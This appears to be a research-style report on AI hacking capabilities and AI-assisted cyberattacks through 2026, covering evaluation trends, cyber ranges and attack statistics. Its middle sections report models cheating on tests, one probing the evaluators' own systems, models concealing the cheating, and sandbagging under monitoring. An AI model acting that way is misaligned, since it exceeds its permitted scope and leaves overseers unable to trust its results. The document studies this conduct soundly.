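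The human times are rough too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It had only a few timings for the six longest tasks. If an expert was slow on a task, every model that solved it would look more capable.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, separately estimated the doubling time using 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder reports that it found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. At the faster rate, the 16-minute horizon in the example would grow to about 69 minutes in a year. Lyptus's three-hour estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex is a 50% horizon, so it is not directly comparable with AISI's 80% figures. The doubling times are easier to compare, because both horizons grow at the same rate if b stays the same from model to model. In November 2025, AISI found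 the same 8-month doubling time at both the 50% and 80% levels.

According to AISI, software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, because Lyptus used METR's method and all three organisations were tracking the progress of the same few developers. It seems safe to conclude that the horizon was doubling roughly every four to six months up to early 2026. There is little evidence for any particular rate since then.

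### How the token budget changes the answer

AISI's trend figures come from tests that limit each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models are comparable. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate a horizon from its tasks. AISI also uses a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that both choices understate what a model can do.

A cap like this mattered less for earlier models because, as AISI explains, they soon lost track of what they were doing and mostly failed even with a bigger budget. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated 80% horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is rough, since it exceeds the length of the longest task AISI had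 listed a few weeks earlier.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months, for example, to about 2.9 months.

A token cap affects longer tasks most. In the tests that AISI analysed, agents used thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A model that fails a long task may therefore have had the ability to complete it but too few tokens. Even in AISI's set of short cyber tasks, agents solved about 8% only when they had 10 million tokens or more.

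Extra tokens help more on some tasks than on others. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in hacking, where an exploit either works or fails. This suggests that tests that cap tokens understate cyber capability more than they do many other skills.

### Attacks on whole networks

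Short tasks test one skill at a time. AISI built two cyber ranges to find out whether models could combine those skills. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers, divided into four separate parts, and taking it over requires 32 steps. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery.

A UK AISI study found that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones in August 2024, with a budget of 10 million tokens. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with the same budget. The best single run in the study reached step 22. Models did much worse on Cooling Tower, where the newest averaged fewer than two steps.

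Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack, taking over the whole company network in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

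AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It was the first model to complete both ranges. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that Mythos Preview's improvement came from a newer version of the same model, so a test result can go out of date without a new product release.

With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and six with a rate of about 31% to 83%. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could therefore be partly luck, but luck cannot explain the rise from fewer than two steps to complete takeovers.

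By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. That month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved the range in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. AISI had estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

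Kimi K3's single success matters more when an attacker can start again unnoticed, because the attacker then needs to succeed only once and the nine failed attempts use up only tokens. In a monitored network, the first failure might get the attacker shut out. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 had no confirmed successes on FrontierCyber, where nobody has laid out a route for the model to find.

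### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones is easier than a real company's network in several ways. The agent starts with access to the network, which a real attacker must first gain. The designers built in a route to the end, so the agent can rely on one existing. The range has no defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. RAND's challenges had no defenders either. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that such models can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems when someone directs them to and gives them access.

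The lack of defenders matters because current models seem relatively weak at staying hidden. In Irregular's set of short challenges, Astra succeeded every time at vulnerability research and simulated network attacks. It succeeded 52% of the time at evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is limited evidence, since the whole set contains only 22 challenges. Still, evasion was the one area where Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, while it was much better at nearly everything else.

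Results from the ranges are relevant to real attacks, because many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night and some have never had anyone watching at all. An undefended range may be a fair model of those networks, though it is probably a poor model of a large bank's.

### Cheating

A model can also pass a test by cheating, which AISI defines as breaking the rules of a task or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Examples include searching the internet for a published solution and attacking the software that runs the test. AISI does not use the term to imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

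Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because AISI searched the records of each run with another AI model, which may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

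In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. Internet access makes a test more realistic but more dangerous. AISI saw this danger again in July 2026, when agents in a trial of a new range acted against real people and organisations.

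Models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore has people read the records before it publishes a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its figures, but this review cannot rule out cases that nobody noticed. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

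If a model cheated successfully in a tenth of its runs and would otherwise have failed those runs, its score would be ten percentage points too high. That could reverse a close comparison between two models, but it could not explain the change on AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025 and which Mythos Preview completed 73% of the time a year later.

Models could also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A failed test would then understate what the model can do. In OpenAI tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra would do so without instruction, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no cases of sandbagging. But a developer that relies on a low score to show that a model is safe to release also has to show that the model was trying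 to do well.

### Tests that have become too easy

Hacking benchmarks have quickly become saturated, meaning that the best models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. Scores on Cybench, a widely used public benchmark, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. On Irregular's hard challenges, which it keeps private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, success rates rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. The private results make it unlikely that public scores rose only because models had memorized the answers.

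Other tests are also becoming too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, which it had used to decide whether a model reached the High level of cyber capability. The strongest models solve nearly all of UK AISI's short tasks, even with the cap on tokens. When UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench in July 2026, the most capable models took full control in an average of 20 of its 41 tasks. By September, Astra had a perfect score on it. By December, two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test.

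Some of the replacement benchmarks may not last either. SRE-Bench uses privately written programs that no model can have seen in training, yet Astra solved 99.2% of it when OpenAI allowed four attempts. Models can't at first rely on memory in tests based on newly disclosed flaws, but later models will have those flaws in their training data, so testers will have to rebuild these tests for almost every generation of models.

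AI systems have more room to improve on tests with real targets. Astra failed 140 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges. It also failed 12 of the 22 challenges in Sandbox Bench, a new OpenAI test of software similar to what the company uses to isolate agents internally, although Sol had solved only one. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and people or software that respond to intrusions in real time. These would measure how well AI systems operate against active defenses, which current ranges do not test.

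Tests on real products now matter most, but outsiders cannot rerun them and check the results as they can with Cybench. When a model succeeds, it may have found a flaw in software that millions of people use, and the tester has to tell the maker and keep the details secret until a patch is out. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, and Irregular described its findings only in general terms.

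## Real attacks: what has been observed and what can be inferred

As of December 2026, attackers are certainly using AI against real governments, companies and schools. It is much less clear how many of those attacks would have happened without AI.

### The November 2025 case

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to attack organisations around the world (30, according to IBM). Anthropic believed the hackers worked for the Chinese state. It said that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, people stepped in for a few important decisions, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

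If a group hands a share s of its work to AI, the same staff can run at most 1/(1 − s) times as many intrusions, which is five times as many at 80% and ten times at 90%. The real gain was probably smaller, because people have to check an agent's work. Anthropic noted that Claude sometimes claimed to have found login details that turned out not to work.

Claude's share of the work also does not measure uplift, which is how much Claude added to what the attackers could have done without it. A state-backed group has skilled staff and might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, only more slowly. Outsiders could not recalculate Claude's share either, because Anthropic held the records of what Claude had done.

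### The months before the rise

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in attacks. They knew of no fully autonomous attack and could not judge how AI had affected the total number of attacks.

Security companies made stronger claims. The same month, CrowdStrike reported that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year, according to Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*. In April, KELA's *Cybercrime Hits Record Scale with 2.86 Billion Credentials Stolen in 2025* (2026) reported a 45% rise in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. KELA, which sells information about cyber threats, said autonomous malicious AI had contributed to a record surge in cybercrime.

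CrowdStrike's figure is compatible with no change in the total, because criminals may have started using AI in campaigns they would have run anyway. KELA's 45% figure covers all ransomware, but ransomware can increase for many reasons, and the figure does not isolate the effect of AI.

Britain's official count gives little support to either company. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate then held fairly steady at about four a week, and that the agency's head, speaking at its 2026 conference, traced most of the incidents to hostile governments. The count more than doubled before Anthropic's case and levelled off while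 AI models were improving quickly, which is some evidence against a simple link between better AI and more major attacks. The evidence is weak because the count leaves out smaller break-ins, where automation would probably show up first.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but as late as 22 September Martin wrote that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research from August in which security companies likewise described faster attacks by familiar methods. Until early autumn, the caution of Bengio and colleagues about the total number of attacks therefore looked right.

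### What happened in autumn 2026

The first sharp rise in a public count of breaches came from Japan. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day. Observers suspect that AI was involved in many of these cases, but its role has not been confirmed in each one.

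State-backed groups were active in the same month. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes a campaign that CrowdStrike attributed to a group based in China. The campaign targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malicious software at nine of them. Microsoft reported another campaign, in which a group aligned with the Chinese state used access taken from the software supplier ConnectWise to get into customers' systems. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

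Martin notes that attackers also compromised the European Commission in October, reportedly with the help of an AI tool. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) describes how the ransomware group 3AM partly automated its attacks on schools. In November someone attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and the prime minister said the attacker had used AI. Canada's government made a similar statement about attacks on its own digital infrastructure, according to *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026).

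The NCSC reported the "marked rise" since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that victims came from several sectors and that the consequences ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of a system. The attackers used only known weaknesses, and the agency judged that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

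Switzerland announced its first confirmed cases the same week. In The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), the director of the Swiss cybersecurity agency counts five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and drinking water suppliers, and two of those three succeeded. The agency reported no major disruption and did not name the victims or the attackers. Two days earlier, it had said that the agents got in every time, and it did not explain the change.

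That autumn, the headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The Swiss cases suggest that this estimate was too long, at least for break-ins that do not cut off a service.

American agencies gave less detail. CISA, the agency responsible for protecting civilian government networks and infrastructure, referred to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. It gave no number and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. The FBI, which also named no victims, warned on 5 December of campaigns that had been running worldwide since at least October, and added law enforcement to the list of targets.

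### How autonomous the attacks were

These cases make the February judgement about autonomy partly out of date. Johnson reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target, asked the AI for a way in, and gave it almost no further guidance. Within ninety minutes, the agent had found and exploited a vulnerability. Italy's national response team described agents that ran in parallel without human input and broke into a large number of systems within a few hours.

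According to The Hacker News, however, people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents in the campaigns documented so far. The Argentine case comes close to a "fully autonomous" attack if the attack begins after someone has picked a victim. If choosing the victim is part of the attack, the clearest examples are the incidents of summer 2026 in which AI agents attacked systems without orders.

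The definition may matter less to defenders than how much time an attacker must spend on each victim. An attacker who spends five minutes naming each target can get through about a hundred in a working day, and a hospital among them is no better off because a person chose it.

### What it would take to show that AI caused the rise

The effect of AI on the number of attacks is a difference between two quantities:

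effect = attacks that happened − attacks that would have happened without AI

Nobody can observe the second quantity, and the first is uncertain too, because agencies count reports. The number of reports is roughly:

reports = attacks × share detected × share of those reported

Suppose attacks rise by 50%, victims detect 30% of them instead of 20%, and they report two-thirds of what they detect instead of half. Reports then triple (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.33), although attacks have risen by only 50%.

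The same formula applies to Japan, where reports per day rose nearly eightfold or more. If the number of attacks had stayed the same, detection and reporting together would have had to improve about eightfold in roughly half a year, which is hard to believe. A single breach at a shared supplier could more plausibly have caused a misleading jump, if hundreds of its clients each filed a report. Without such an event, attacks in Japan probably did increase, though by how much is a guess.

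Detection could bias the counts in either direction. The NCSC considers current AI attack tools noisy and easy to detect. If criminals replaced careful human intruders with noisy agents, recorded attacks would rise even if the true number did not. But the Italian team warned that each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic on its own, so an organisation that doesn't examine the pattern may miss the attack. Publicity may also affect the count. All five Swiss cases came to light within a few days, around the time of the agency's first notice, perhaps because victims had just learned what to look for.

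Which victims come forward also distorts the apparent success rate. In Switzerland, the attackers succeeded in four of five cases (80%). In the October campaign against ministries and other organisations, they planted malicious software at nine of more than 200 targets (under 5%). This difference doesn't show that the Swiss agents were better, because some of the Swiss victims had volunteered their cases, and an organisation is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. CrowdStrike's count for the October campaign included targets where the attack failed.

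The number of attack tools is an even worse guide to the number of attacks. One AI tool came out in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks. It disappeared from its main download site on 8 October after reports of abuse. Researchers later found 8,427 installations publicly visible on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belong to security researchers, and any one installation may have been used against a thousand organisations or none. The Swiss agency's finding that freely reachable AI attack tools had nearly doubled since October has the same limitation.

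If the removal had worked, a fall in attacks over the following weeks would have been good evidence that the tool had been causing them. But copies kept spreading, so the removal could not provide that evidence.

### Old weaknesses and the missing comparison

The NCSC's finding about old weaknesses does not mean that AI made little difference. The agency wrote that the tools give attackers "no new capability", but also that they provide "an uplift in capability". The two statements are compatible if the first refers to individual steps and the second to speed, cost and persistence. An attacker who learns no new techniques but can try known ones on far more systems will still break into more of them.

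Martin quotes the agency's example of a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years and that AI can now find in minutes. Without AI, some owners attacked in 2026 might have been attacked by a human in 2029 instead, so AI would have brought the harm forward without adding to the eventual total. For other owners, the attack does add to the total, because nobody would otherwise have found the key or the owner would have replaced the system first.

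If AI is mainly using up a backlog of old weaknesses, attacks should fall again as owners fix those weaknesses or attackers exhaust them. If new weaknesses appear as fast as owners repair the old ones, the rate of attacks should stay high. A few months of data are not enough to tell which is happening. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency, expects something like the first outcome. He compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the brush, according to Johnson.

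Comparing types of attack would help sooner. AI agents should make it much easier to break into neglected systems that face the internet, but should be less help to an employee who steals files from the office. If reports of such break-ins rose by 80% and reports of employee theft rose by 20%, better reporting might explain 20 percentage points of the rise in break-ins, and the other 60 would be a first estimate of the effect of AI. This estimate would be rough, since dishonest employees can use AI too. As a second check, researchers could keep the same decoy computers online and record every attempt to break in, so that the results don't depend on victims noticing or reporting attacks.

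Some of the circumstantial evidence is fairly good. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC thought it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The agency described this pattern before it happened, so its account is more credible than an explanation invented afterwards. The timing also fits, since the tool came out in July, the FBI traced its malicious use back to at least August, and Britain and Japan saw their increases from September and October.

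AI probably caused a real increase in break-ins in the autumn of 2026. Agencies in several countries reported similar attacks within weeks of each other, and reporting habits are unlikely to have changed in all of those countries at once. No one can yet reliably estimate the size of the increase.

### Whether the attacks are worse

The evidence on severity is mixed. The Swiss break-ins caused no major disruption. The NCSC's cases included temporary outages and footholds that attackers could use to do more later, so some of the damage may not have happened yet. Faster attacks leave defenders less time to respond, but they don't necessarily do more harm.

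Measures of the severity of ransomware, the best-documented crime of this type, have moved in opposite directions. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Sophos of 2,158 IT and cybersecurity leaders in 17 countries. The median ransom demand fell by 65%, but the cost of recovery rose, so the fall in demands does not show that attacks became less harmful.

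A larger number of attacks can also make each one worse. Kobie reports that some security companies have turned away victims because they had no staff free to help. An ordinary break-in may do more damage if the victim has to wait a week for an expert.

### Who supplies the numbers

AI companies are well placed to see misuse of their own models because they can read the instructions attackers type. But the NCSC links the autumn attacks largely to cheap open models and illegal resellers, so the developers' reports probably miss many of them. Companies also choose which cases to publish. A disclosure can show that a company is vigilant, and incidentally that its model is powerful, but it can also embarrass the company or attract a lawsuit. It's hard to say which motive is usually stronger, so there is no simple way to correct for this selection.

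Security companies investigate many of the break-ins and hold data that nobody else has, but they also sell protection against the threat they measure. In late November the news agency Reuters asked 16 of them about their work, and they reported increases in breaches of 30% to 100%. Kobie opens the article by stating that breaches have doubled, the top of that range, and mentions that not all of the companies agree about the rise. The companies' caseloads may also overstate the rise, because a victim whom one company turns away will call another, and both may record the call. But a company already working at full capacity cannot record more cases, however many attacks there are.

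Government agencies do not sell security products, which makes their agreement with the companies more persuasive. But they have their own aims. The NCSC, for example, published its warnings partly to get organisations to spend more on security, and a frightening account serves that purpose better.

### The claim that AI is linked to 84% of ransomware attacks

The headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), published on 14 October, refers to 84% of attacks, but the article's first sentence refers to attacks on 84% of surveyed victims. The number comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), an annual survey by Semperis, a company that sells protection and recovery for the systems that control who can log in to a network. Semperis says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way".

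That phrase covers two very different things. In the survey, 40% of respondents had been victims of an AI-based attack, and 44% said that attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI agents or systems. In the second group AI was a target or a way in, and the attacker may have used no AI at all. The two figures add up to 84%, so Semperis probably combined them. If respondents could choose only one answer, adding the figures is correct. If they could choose both, the sum counts some victims twice:

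share with either = 40% + 44% − share with both

If the two experiences were independent, about 18% of respondents would have had both, and 66% would have had at least one. In any case, the relevant figure for whether criminals attack with AI is closer to 40%.

The share of victims that experienced AI can be much higher than the share of attacks that used it, because one victim can suffer several attacks. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a sample of 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that ransomware had hit at least once. About 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If 100 victims suffered three attacks each, and 84 of them experienced AI in just one of the three, AI would have affected 84% of the victims but only 28% of the attacks (84 of 300).

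It is also unclear how respondents could tell whether attackers had used AI. A victim may notice that the intruder was fast or that the ransom note was well written, but a skilled person can manage both without AI. And because Semperis surveyed only victims in a single year, the 84% figure cannot show that such attacks became more common, even though Semperis (2026) announced "increases in AI-driven attacks" in the headline of its press release.

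In a July survey, two-thirds of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack on them more effective (Palmer, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). But victims see only the attack that took place, so they can do little more than guess how the same criminals would have done without AI.

### The 2025 claim that MIT withdrew

A similar number had already failed under scrutiny. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues stated in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two at Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products.

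The paper's more exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. The paper lists eight criminal groups that it describes as AI-enabled, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272. The figure evidently includes every attack by a group believed to use AI, whether or not AI played any part in it. If the groups had used AI in one attack out of ten, the share of AI-assisted attacks would have been about 8%. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that used no AI.

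The claim grew stronger as it spread. The paper's statistics section attributes the attacks to "AI-enabled Threat Actors", while its summary describes them as AI-driven. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, September 2025) then stated that AI had powered the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic was not theoretical.

Security researchers then ridiculed the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it almost complete nonsense, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT's business school withdrew the paper and, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, announced a revised version.

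Semperis avoided that mistake by asking victims about their own attacks instead of classifying whole criminal groups as AI users. But both figures rest on a definition so broad that it includes attacks in which the criminals may not have used AI, and headlines reported both figures without that definition.

Beaumont's own argument has also become weaker. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him pointing out that companies which investigate break-ins kept finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. In 2025 this was a fair reply to a paper that offered no evidence from individual attacks. By late 2026 AI agents were breaking in through these same kinds of weaknesses, so an old cause no longer counts against the use of AI. Investigators need other evidence of AI use, such as the attacker's instructions to the model, which CrowdStrike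 described in the Argentine case.

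## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Nobody can count the attacks that AI-assisted repairs prevented, so the rise in attacks in autumn 2026 does not show that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Researchers call this comparison the offence-defence balance, which *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them.

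A common measure of the balance between attack and defence is the ratio of their costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1. The ratio depends on who is attacking whom, and why. A gang that will take money from any victim has an easier task than a spy who needs files from a particular ministry.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings, including the extent of the damage. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to move it towards defence either way. That may be right for a government choosing between defensive measures, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs some idea of whom the release will help over the next few months.

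### The case for defenders

Owners can search their software for flaws before they release it, while attackers usually have to wait until the release. The number of flaws in any one version of a program is also finite, so each repair leaves fewer to find. A single patch protects everyone who installs it, so one repair can undo the work of many attackers.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is an example of an owner searching for vulnerabilities first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone can read Firefox's source code, so Mozilla's advantage was early access to the model.

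The AI Cyber Challenge tested whether software could both find and repair flaws. DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final in 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams' systems searched the code for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. Axios gave the share found as 77% because DARPA at first put the number of planted flaws at 70.

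An owner would usually run one such system, not seven. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, also found that many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. Ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the 63 under laboratory conditions. Two of the top three systems stopped working partway through the final, and the winner built most of its lead by continuing to run. Today's models would probably find more flaws but would not necessarily make the systems more reliable.

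Repairs are also harder to check than to write. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write patches for the planted flaws, at a cost of about $341 in model fees. People then spent two person-weeks checking the results by hand, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong.

Developers keep adding flaws as they write new code, so defenders could search indefinitely without removing them all, even if the number of flaws at any time is finite. If each month developers added 100 flaws and defenders removed a tenth of the existing ones, the total would settle at about 1,000. If defenders removed a fifth instead, it would settle at about 500.

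Patching shared code can also help attackers. Many products contain the same basic code, so a flaw in it may require several companies to coordinate their patches. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more such cases as people use AI tools to examine the same code. If one company publishes its patch early, it may reveal the flaw to attackers while the other companies' customers are still exposed.

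### The case for attackers

An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to close them all. If a company has 200 weaknesses and a 99% chance of closing each, its chance of closing them all is about 13%.

To do damage, an intruder who has broken into a network still has to move through it unnoticed, which even GPT-6 Astra often failed to do in tests. A single flaw is most dangerous to an organisation that has no other defences. Anthropic recommends measures that help even when a patch is late, such as secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs.

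Attackers can also afford to fail. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that an AI agent does not need to be an expert hacker, because cheap attempts make even a low success rate profitable. An attack pays on average if:

chance of success × gain from a success > cost of an attempt

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. With open-weight models, the same attempt costs about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a successful attack brings in $10,000, the attacker recovers the cost of the tokens with one success in 117 attempts using Opus, or one in 8,400 using DeepSeek. The cheapest model is also less capable, and attackers have other costs, but they can still tolerate many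 failures.

A hospital cannot install a security update right away if the update has even a 1% chance of stopping the machines that monitor patients. Staff have to test it first, and attackers can still exploit the flaw in the meantime.

Attackers also benefit because many system owners install patches late or never. The attackers who hit British victims in autumn 2026 used only known weaknesses, so finding new flaws sooner would have done little to help those victims.

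### How the balance can change direction

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides improve at once. In their model, a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is:

usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker can use only those the defender hasn't found. If each side finds 100, the attacker can use 90 of them. If each finds 500, the attacker can use 250, but if each finds 900, the number falls to 90. Better discovery on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half, further improvement helps the defender, who misses fewer of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive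 scaling.

This simple version assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Because one effect favours attackers and the other favours defenders, Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term impact of automation "ambiguous".

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, and this assumption now looks like the most important one. To relax it, let r be the share of the defenders' finds that owners have actually repaired on their machines:

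usable flaws = A × (1 − r × D/N)

If each side finds 900 flaws and owners have repaired 30% of the defenders' finds, the attacker can use 657 flaws, compared with 90 if owners had repaired all of them. If the repaired share, r, stays below one half, there is no turning point, and better discovery on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Having similar tools also helps defenders less in this case, because attackers can still use flaws that both sides have found but nobody has repaired.

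### What early access has produced

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing. The group included launch partners and, according to Anthropic, over 40 other organisations. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, the project uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical in severity.

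It is much harder to tell how many of the flaws the partners repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software silently, so outsiders can count only the repairs to open-source software. In June, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

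The backlog of reported vulnerabilities has grown. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97, or 6%. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The share with known patches doubled, but the number without them rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

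These figures also give a rough upper limit on how quickly flaws are fixed. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those reports after more than five months. The share of real flaws that were fixed may be higher, because some reports were mistaken and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The count also includes minor flaws, which are less urgent.

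Anthropic gave a much shorter average in May, saying that serious flaws took two weeks to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the ones that are taking longest to fix.

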